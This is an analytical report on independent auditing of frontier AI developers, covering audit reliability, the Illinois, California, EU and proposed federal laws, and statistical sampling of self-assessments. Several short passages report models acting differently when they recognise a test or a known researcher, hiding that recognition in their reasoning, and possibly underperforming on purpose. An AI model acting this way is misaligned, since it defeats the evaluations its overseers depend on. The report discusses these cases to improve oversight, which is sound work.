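If two auditing tools each miss 10% of problems and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same problem 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, that rises to about 5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive this correlation from an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent opinions. Adding more judges would hardly help, because *n* judges with correlation *ρ* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions, which never exceeds two when *ρ* is 0.5. The judges in that experiment were rating text, though, and the misses of auditing tools may be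 more or less correlated.

METR's investigation shows why this matters, because the model that helped it read OpenAI's transcripts had also taken part in the attack. On the technology scale, the model-assisted reading would score 0 or close to it, except where METR's researchers checked the transcripts themselves. If the overall grade is the lowest score on any scale, METR's independence from OpenAI would not raise it.

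Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault that the audited system had missed. For an outside firm that uses the audited company's model family and tamper-evident records, their worst-case figure is 8.9%. For an internal team with different technology and fully protected records, it is 51.6%. This suggests that companies should pay for different technology before they pay for outside auditors.

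That conclusion is tentative because the percentages rest on assumed values, not measured ones. The calculation assumes that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds. That looks optimistic after Gujarat, where auditors paid by the plants failed to report most violations of the particle limit, although some had probably never taken the measurements. If the firm reported a smaller share, who appoints and pays the auditor would matter more.

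The overall grade also leaves out useful information. The internal team gets a 1 overall, although it does better in the calculation than an audit that scores 2 on every scale. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three scores. They also want every important record to state what it covers, because a genuine log can still leave out, for example, every conversation that was not in English.

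### How mature are AI audits?

Most auditors do not yet have a settled method to apply. Davis and colleagues reviewed what they call system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with the software, people and other systems around it. Such an audit might catch a model that refuses a request in a chat but complies when it runs as part of an agent. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that treated these interactions as central.

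The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches and cover 33 qualities to assess, including accuracy, fairness and trust. One document lists 18 qualities. About two-thirds of the documents propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification, and nearly 75% describe internal audits. Some don't distinguish the model from the system it is part of. One study set out to audit systems for detecting skin cancer but measured only how well their models classified images.

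The review's searches date from November 2024, so it misses the recent audits of frontier developers. Fewer than 30% of its documents concern general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Many of the rest are about healthcare or hiring, where buyers already see products advertised as "audited". Auditors use so many approaches that two products with that label may have passed entirely different checks.

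Davis and colleagues identify access as a major constraint on designing these audits. If a hospital's chatbot runs on another company's model, the chatbot's seller can show an auditor its own software but not the model's training records. Only about a quarter of the documents discuss involving outside vendors.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes one of the few attempts to test a complete assessment method on real systems. The method, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out whom assessors should interview at each stage of a system's life and what they should ask. The assessors then rate each part of the work, and its results, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and recommend improvements.

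The researchers tried it on two systems. At a large private company, they interviewed four people about a tool for labelling business documents. The company had built it largely because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted the tool's intended users, and one interviewee described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance. A staff member who used it wanted to know how it was affecting people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

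A test of either model alone would probably have missed these problems, which supports interviewing people. Six outside experts also found the method generally sound and usable, although one thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. But the trial tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they couldn't compare what people told them with what the systems did. Both cases were retrospective, and the company had already retired its tool. No one tested whether following the recommendations improves a system.

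The experts also doubted that companies would volunteer for outside assessment. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, since its own staff knew the system better. The researchers suggest assessing projects very early, when faults are cheaper to fix. If an assessor had asked the future users of the document tool whether they wanted it, the company might have avoided the cost of building it.

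### When a model passes but is still unsafe

Even with greater access, an auditor may still use a poor test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test for help with biological weapons that actually measures general knowledge of microbiology. Similarly, if every request in a test of refusals contains a word like "bomb", a model can pass by refusing requests that contain the word, yet answer the same requests when they are phrased in neutral language. A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score, so the auditor should include harmless requests and report how many of those the model refuses.

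Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a test of its political answers. A model that notices a test may refuse a request it would otherwise answer, and it may not mention that it has noticed. For case studies from its own audits, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, but warned that this was far from enough to show that the model hadn't noticed the test.

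The auditor's identity can also affect the result. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that some software gives the model the user's email address, and that models can recognise some people by their writing style alone. When a model recognised the user as a known AI researcher or as someone from certain AI organisations, it could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. A well-known auditor might therefore get an answer that the model would refuse to give a stranger.

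The effects were small on average and varied between models, but they are becoming harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the study, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer do. An auditor can reduce the problem by hiding its identity or using several identities. Chiodo would also sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. That is a good reason to keep running staged tests, but auditors can still use ordinary conversations to check whether the model refuses as often outside the tests as in them.

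Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model, its filters and the tools it can use. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would name the version and settings it covers and lapse when they change materially. But nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count. Developers might put off useful repairs if every adjustment to a filter cancelled the certificate, but if few adjustments did, the certificate would soon be out of date.

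All this work needs people who are hard to find. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, since nobody can properly audit a job they don't understand. To check whether a model refuses requests about weapons, a team might need a biologist, a security specialist, a statistician and someone who knows how models are trained. Few organisations employ all of them, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists from elsewhere and take responsibility for the whole result. This makes better use of the experts available, but they remain scarce.

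### Trade secrets and security

Companies often object, with some reason, that giving auditors deep access would expose trade secrets and help criminals. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers. A detailed description of how a filter recognises dangerous requests would also help people get around it. Developers may also worry that an auditor working for several of them will pass on what it learns.

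Auditors can examine most of a developer's secrets without taking them away, by working on the developer's premises, using computers that the developer monitors, under a contract that makes them liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger often let a small "clean team" study confidential figures but keep it out of decisions in which knowing the figures would create a conflict of interest. Developers could also divide an audit so that the person who examines the filters never sees the training data.

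Some technical methods let an auditor test a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. One is to run the tests in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors need such protection too, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to refuse those particular questions.

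Trade secrets law is also less of an obstacle than companies sometimes suggest. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, writes that EU trade secrets law allows companies to disclose secrets to public authorities when other laws require it in the public interest. She supports "qualified transparency", in which expert bodies can inspect a system fully but must keep what they learn confidential. The AI Act's notified bodies may examine a model only after other methods have failed, but they can do so without making its secrets public. A private auditor without a legal right of access needs the company's consent, but a company that grants access under a strict confidentiality agreement is still taking steps to protect its secrets.

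Other industries have accepted this level of access for years. Davis and colleagues mention a shared inspection programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems under audit, even though device manufacturers also have trade secrets.

Deciding what the public may read is harder. Brundage and colleagues propose a full report for the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, with a shortened or redacted version for everyone else. For the claim about refusals, the public version could give the number of tests, the failure rate and the auditor's conclusion, but leave out the wording that got past the filter.

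A company that can redact an auditor's report might also remove findings that are merely embarrassing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers bring in outside evaluators. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that asks for a right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

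Chiodo goes too far, since an auditor that published a working method for getting around a filter would do real harm. But the company shouldn't have the final say on deletions. An outside body could read the full report and decide whether each deletion was justified, and the public version could mark where the deletions are. Another risk of Amodei's plan is that evaluators who share an office and socialise with the staff may find it hard to criticise them. Rotating the individual evaluators, as researchers recommend for factory audits, would reduce this risk.

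The Frontier Model Forum sees a more limited role for outside assessors. It lists three uses for their assessments: confirming that a developer's own tests and reasoning are sound, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. In the Forum's view, outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, and assessors should receive only the minimum information they need.

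This is partly reasonable, because outsiders can't run a company's daily safety work. However, experts who help a developer design its own tests are not auditing it, and if they work under its control, ISO/IEC's standard would count them as first parties. The Frontier Model Forum also describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they may investigate. A developer that decides what information is necessary can deny an auditor access to the model that doesn't refuse requests.

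## Which laws now call for outside audits of AI, and what do they ask of the auditor?

Until now, frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to bring in an auditor and how much to show it. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of the largest developers. California will regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, Virginia is studying whether to license them, and a bill in Congress would go further than any state. In the EU, the largest online platforms must already have a yearly audit, and a voluntary code commits developers to outside tests of their most capable models.

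These schemes cover whole companies or general-purpose models, while New York City's bias audits and the EU's notified bodies assess particular products, such as hiring software or medical devices.

### Who needs an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to put safety duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

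The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its main duties on the same large frontier developers as California's SB 53, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who begins work that month will have very little conduct to examine. A developer could instead wait until December to hire its first auditor, but the first report would then not appear until 2029.

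Neither of the two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires anyone to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". The text of the first law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating especially qualified auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

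The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, unregistered auditors may not sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably count as such an audit, but SB 53 doesn't require that check. A 2025 draft would have required it every year from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the final law left it out.

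Virginia's HB 797 only orders a study, in which a legislative commission must recommend how the state could license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A New York bill from May 2026 would add outside verification to that state's safety law. It was still in committee when Smith Moses (2026) gave it a 35% chance of passing.

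The most ambitious proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July. On 10 September, MLex (2026) described federal AI legislation as stalled. The bill would require a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO. Its lower revenue threshold is far below Illinois's, so the bill would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on training but still earns relatively little.

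### Following a plan or having a good one

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test each model for two weeks before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, but stops after three days. An Illinois auditor should report this, because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks and the audit checks whether they do. If the developer had committed to only three days, the auditor would have no deviation to report, even if three days was too short. The auditor's recommendations also concern how the developer can better comply with the law, and the report need not include an opinion on whether a model is safe enough to release.

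The Illinois audit also has a gap around incidents. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, but this duty is in a different section of the law from the ones the auditor must check. The auditor can examine the developer's procedure for identifying and responding to incidents, because the framework has to cover it. However, the law does not clearly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported every reportable incident to the state.

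The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit is narrower still, since it covers only the framework. In the bill's separate IVO assessments, an IVO would judge whether the framework, and the way the company runs it, is good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The developer in the example could no longer pass just by promising three days of testing and then doing them.

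This test is hard to apply and may be too lenient. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model has benefits of $5 billion and a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $2 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, although few people would knowingly accept a 2% chance of such a disaster. A second IVO might put the chance at 1 in 10 and fail the same model, and no existing test could show which was right. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, but each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence.

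An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish both minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis of July 2026. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO.

### Who may audit, who chooses and who pays

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor needs no licence, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. The fee must not depend on the audit's result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

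The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but it is unclear whether a consulting contract does, or free use of a developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI. The law also doesn't limit how many years in a row an auditor can keep the same client.

California's AB 1405 is more detailed. A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls could not audit them. It also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

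Registration shows little about an auditor's competence. Applicants list their qualifications, describe their services in up to 500 words, and submit a procedure that names the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The law doesn't require officials to test any of this, and the register must carry a notice that the state isn't endorsing anyone. The register will at least let clients look up auditors and give people a place to report suspected misconduct.

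Licensed accountants can satisfy most of AB 1405's requirements by following their own profession's rules, and their existing state board investigates complaints about them, which avoids regulating them twice. But while a licence shows that an accountant can plan an audit and document evidence, it doesn't show that they can tell when a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

The IVOs that California designates under SB 813 may also take payment from the company they assess, at reasonable market rates and on terms that don't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act would set a stricter standard for IVOs, requiring them to show independence from the AI industry as a whole, not just from one client, and to report where their money comes from. The developer would still choose its own IVO from those licensed. Unlike the successful experiment in Gujarat, none of these schemes assigns auditors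 or pays them from a central fund.

### What the auditor may see

Illinois law gives the auditor a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. It doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so a developer could argue that engineers, and perhaps running models, are not "materials". The auditor could reply that it can't check whether the developer follows its framework without questioning the people who apply it. Until a court or the state's Attorney General settles the point, the auditor's best protection is to negotiate access in its contract and to describe what it received in its report, which must cover the information it reviewed.

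The developer may impose security rules, including a ban on taking notes or copying documents. Some limits are reasonable, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend its findings a year later. The ban might be a bigger problem for an auditor trying to satisfy both Illinois and California with one audit, because California's AB 1405 requires it to keep the documentation behind its results for ten years.

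The FRONTIER Act would require that IVOs get timely access to "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. Security rules for IVOs would have to be narrowly tailored, and an IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see. California gives auditors no right of access, since nobody has to hire them. But a registered auditor must list anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence.

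### Who reads the report

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, an Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact only for reasons listed in the law, such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow.

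If the agency or the Attorney General asks to see the report, the law gives them access to it "with redactions". The audit provisions therefore don't entitle the Attorney General, the only person who can enforce the law, to the full report. The Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit, and legislators seem to have expected the state to receive some unredacted copies, since the law exempts those from public records requests. But the Attorney General needs a reason to sue, and the developer may have blacked out the page that would provide one.

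In California, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the client. SB 813 requires each IVO to report yearly to the legislature and the agency on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The public would get a redacted version. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the original report. Illinois has no such procedure, and adding one would improve its law at little cost.

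### What follows a bad report

The Illinois developer that cut its testing to three days would have to publish the auditor's finding, subject to redactions, but the law doesn't require it to accept the auditor's recommendations. The finding would be useful evidence for the Attorney General, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

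Skipping the audit carries the same maximum penalty. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $1 million or more, so a developer could in theory save money in the first year by skipping it. A large company probably wouldn't, because that would be embarrassing and invite closer attention. But the fine by itself gives it little reason to buy a good audit instead of a cheap one.

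Under California's AB 1405, the agency can remove a bad auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General. AB 1405 sets no consequences for a company that does badly in an audit. SB 813 affects companies indirectly, by letting a court consider an audit when someone sues over harm from an AI system. The audit must have followed a standard identified under the law, and it doesn't decide the case. A developer may therefore want a good audit for its defence, but it can wait to commission one until it expects a good result.

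Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to correct any faults, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. The Commerce Department would receive that judgement within 30 days of the original report. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. But if the IVO thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

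The bill sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that denied its IVO access for a month could owe $30 million. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, but it doesn't have to order any or choose them at random.

An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a strong reason to report faults. But it could also protect its licence by recommending every precaution it could think of, which might make the few that mattered hard to pick out.

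In return, licensed IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. French courts held the certifier of PIP's breast implants responsible for carelessness, which would not be enough under this bill. Supporters fairly argue that no small testing organisation could insure against a disaster costing billions, and that none would apply for a licence without immunity. But immunity would make the threat of losing a licence much more important, and that threat depends on officials being willing to revoke one, perhaps from one of very few IVOs in business.

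### The EU's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced the longest record of compulsory audits in a field comparable to AI. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The act is not an AI law, but these companies rely on AI to recommend posts and detect illegal ones. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to society, and any commitments it has made under the act's codes of conduct.

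Article 37 has stricter rules on independence than the Illinois law. Auditors may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is either of the last two, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, which the Illinois law doesn't require.

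The platform must publish the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential material from the public version but must send the complete version to the European Commission. A negative opinion doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but breaches of the act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Platforms published the first reports in November 2024, after audits done mostly by large accounting firms. The auditors typically found that a platform met most of its duties but fell short on some. They declined to give an opinion on matters that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports were of little help on several of the most disputed points. Article 37 allows auditors to do this if they explain why, and they have good reason not to contradict a regulator in the middle of a case.

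Auditors also relied on the platforms' own interpretations of vague terms such as "reasonable" or "effective". Such an audit can confirm that a platform does what it considers reasonable, much as an Illinois audit will confirm that a developer follows a framework it wrote itself. Shortly before the reports appeared, Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, warned that such laws turn speech moderation into a compliance exercise and favour what companies can count.

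It is hard to tell whether the audits have made platforms behave better, because every platform above the threshold is audited and none were randomly exempted for comparison. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the act, but it had opened the investigation two years earlier, before anyone had published an audit.

### Outside tests under the EU's code of practice

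The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't require outsiders to take part. Developers can commit to outside testing by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, that lets them show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

During the drafting, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that a developer testing its own model is like a student who writes an exam and then grades it. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They also argued that small European companies need outside assessment most, because a start-up that builds on a large developer's model can't demand safety evidence from that developer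 the way a car manufacturer can from a supplier.

The final code adopted much of this proposal. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must treat the lack of independent evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

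Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer first judges whether they apply. It could offer evaluators low pay and only ten days with the model, then truthfully report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The Commission's AI Office can question that explanation. It receives the developer's report on each model, along with any available reports from outside evaluators.

The code's evaluations also differ from an audit because they measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, without checking the whole company against a fixed standard. They complement the Illinois law, whose auditors check the company's compliance but may never test a model. After release, signatories give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies.

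Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for breaking the AI Act but not for breaking the code, so a developer without outside evaluators may avoid a fine by showing that it met its legal duties another way.

### Can a law create a profession?

The most common objection to the Illinois law is that hardly anyone is qualified to carry it out. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column for accountants, that the statute orders an audit while describing "a profession that does not exist". The law's wording supports this complaint, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and none exist for the safety of frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals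 for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Citizen Portal reports that a witness for California's Chamber of Commerce made a similar case, calling an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature" because a register without clear standards would promote uneven audits and breed distrust. Legislators responded by requiring auditors to explain the basis for claims about their methods, which helps careful clients but doesn't set clear standards.

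Supporters reply that a profession of AI auditors won't appear until someone has to pay for audits. Soder and Oueslati argue that a mandate gives new evaluators enough certainty to enter the market, and that the resulting competition would lower costs for small developers. The EU's platform audits partly support this argument, because the EU required them before anyone specialised in them, and firms came forward to do the work. But most were accounting firms, so the mandate mainly drew an existing profession into new work.

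Legislators have also given auditors time to prepare. After Anthropic and others raised concerns, Illinois moved its start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the auditor's qualifications, according to the Daily Herald. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available to build the necessary expertise at roughly a year and a half. The six companies behind the White House accord have promised to hire auditors sooner, by the end of December 2026.

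Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. Tying the duty to the supply of IVOs is cleverer than setting a fixed date, but a single small IVO could trigger the duty for every very large developer. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs existed, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were.

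Frontier audits alone may not be enough to support a profession. If ten developers each bought the shallowest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, at $300,000 to $600,000, they would spend $3 million to $6 million a year in total. That would pay for 10 to 20 specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads. Soder and Oueslati cite a forecast of $276 billion a year by 2030 for AI assurance, but that market covers far more than testing a handful of frontier models. Auditors will probably need other work, or deeper and more expensive audits, to keep good staff.

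Requiring audits also doesn't guarantee good auditors. In Gujarat, compulsory pollution audits created a market for false reports. Like Gujarat's old rules, the Illinois law lets clients choose their auditors, and it doesn't provide for anyone to check the auditors' work. The shortage of auditors should ease with time and money, but auditors will still have an incentive to please their clients unless legislators change the rules.

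Illinois could still get stronger rules without amending its law. If Congress passed audit requirements that state officials considered at least equivalent to the state's own, developers could comply with the federal ones instead.

### The schemes compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its two kinds of check differ so much.

| Scheme | Status | Who is checked, and against what | Who chooses and pays | Guaranteed access | Who sees the report | After a bad report |
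|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | **Law not yet applied**; audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers; the law's framework and transparency rules | Developer | "Materials reasonably necessary" | Public and state, both redacted | No duty to fix faults; breaches of the framework cost up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California AB 1405 | **Law not yet applied**; register by 1 January 2029 | Nobody has to have an audit; sets rules for auditors | Client | None | Client | None for the client; a bad auditor can lose its registration |
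| California SB 813 | **Law not yet applied**; criteria by 1 January 2028 | Nobody has to have an audit; sets criteria for IVOs | Client | None | No rule on findings | An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Virginia HB 797 | **Law in force**, but orders only a study | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | **Proposal** | Large frontier developers; their own frameworks | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Public, redacted; Commerce Department also gets an unredacted copy | Violations cost up to $1 million a day |
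| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | **Proposal** | Very large frontier developers; whether they reduce catastrophic risk enough | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Materials, records, staff and systems | Commerce Department in full; public, redacted | Developer must respond; government can suspend a model if the danger is imminent |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | **Law in force**; first reports November 2024 | Very large platforms and search engines; the act and its codes of conduct | Platform | Relevant data and premises, answers to questions | Commission in full; public, with confidential parts removed | Fix or explain within a month; breaches of the act cost up to 6% of turnover |
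| EU code of practice | **Voluntary code** under a law in force; fines possible since August 2026 | Signatories' most capable models; serious risks, with two exceptions | Developer | Enough access to test the model | AI Office | Developer must weigh the results; breaches of the AI Act cost up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

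## How could outside audits make self-assessment more reliable?

Outside auditors are scarce and expensive, but they don't have to assess every AI system from scratch. Companies can keep assessing their own systems if they write the assessments in a form that outsiders can verify, and auditors can then check a sample. The companies' staff have more reason to assess honestly if they can't predict which assessments auditors will check.

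### A self-assessment that others can check

If a company that sells applicant-ranking software writes that it has "taken appropriate steps to minimise bias", an auditor can hardly prove this false. The company could instead claim that version 4.2 shortlists women at no less than 0.8 times the rate of men, at every cut-off from the top 10 to the top 100, on 20,000 applications from last spring. An auditor with the same version and applications can check that claim.

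The company would file its evidence with each claim, in this case the applications, the testing script and the ratio at every cut-off. It would also name the employee who vouches for the claim. The assessment method in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* includes a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, so an assessor can see whom to question.

The company should keep its records while it does the work. If it runs ten tests and reports only the best one, the report will look fine, but a dated log of every test would show the other nine. The log is more convincing if the company can't change it undetected, for example because it deposits a digital fingerprint of each entry with an outside body when it makes the entry.

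A company that chooses its own claims will tend to leave out the awkward ones, so the regulator should set a minimum list of questions. The auditor also needs some freedom to go beyond the list. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of only validating the approach a company has picked. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) recommends involving affected communities in audits. Applicants with disabilities, for instance, might suggest a test that neither the seller nor the auditor had thought of.

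### What a random sample can show

Suppose companies have declared 1,000 systems compliant and 200 of those declarations are wrong. The regulator doesn't know this, and it has enough auditors for 50 audits. If it picks 50 systems at random, about 10 will be noncompliant. If the auditors have an 80% chance of detecting each noncompliant system and never raise a false alarm, they will find about 8.

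The regulator can use those 8 findings to estimate how many of the 1,000 declarations are wrong. The auditors found faults in 16% of the sample, but they miss a fifth of all faults, so the estimate is 0.16/0.8, or 20%. This happens to be exactly right, although another random 50 might have produced 5 findings or 12. The usual 95% margin of error on the 16% is

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/50) ≈ 0.10.

The auditors would therefore find faults in 6% to 26% of all the systems, and dividing by 0.8 gives a true rate of roughly 7% to 33%. (More exact methods for small samples give about 9% to 36%.) This range is wide, but it would show that wrong declarations are not rare, and no regulator has even this much information about AI self-assessments today.

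A regulator can also choose which systems to audit by risk. Suppose it flags 250 of the 1,000 systems because of complaints, weak evidence or past violations, and these include 120 of the 200 faulty ones. The table compares four ways the regulator could use its auditors.

| Audits | Faults found, on average | Estimate of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random from all 1,000 | 8 | 7% to 33% |
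| 200 at random from all 1,000 | 32 | 14% to 26% |
| 50 at random from the flagged 250 | 19 | None, because the other 750 went unchecked |
| 25 at random from the flagged 250 and 25 at random from the rest | 12 | 8% to 32% |

Quadrupling the number of audits only halves the range. Auditing only flagged systems finds the most faults for the money, but a regulator that treated the results as typical of all systems would conclude that about half of all declarations were wrong. Splitting the audits between flagged and unflagged systems finds more faults here than a plain random sample and gives a slightly narrower range, as long as the regulator weights each group's results by its size.

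All these estimates depend on the 80% detection rate. If the auditors catch only 40% of faults, the same 8 findings imply that 400 declarations are wrong, not 200. The regulator can test the rate by sending a second team to the same 50 systems. If that team finds 8 faults and the first team had found 6 of them, the first team's detection rate is about 75%. This estimate will be too high if both teams tend to miss the same faults. Auditors may also report faults that don't exist. If they wrongly failed 5% of the 40 sound systems in the sample, they would add 2 findings to the 8 and harm two honest companies. Companies therefore need a chance to correct factual errors before a report is final, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

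A sample large enough to estimate the error rate may still be too small to deter companies from hiding faults. With 50 audits a year among 1,000 systems, a company with a faulty system has a 5% chance of being audited and a 4% chance of being caught. By the incentive formula, a company that gains €2 million by hiding a fault would profit unless the fine exceeded €50 million. With a fine of €15 million, the regulator would need about 170 audits a year to remove that profit.

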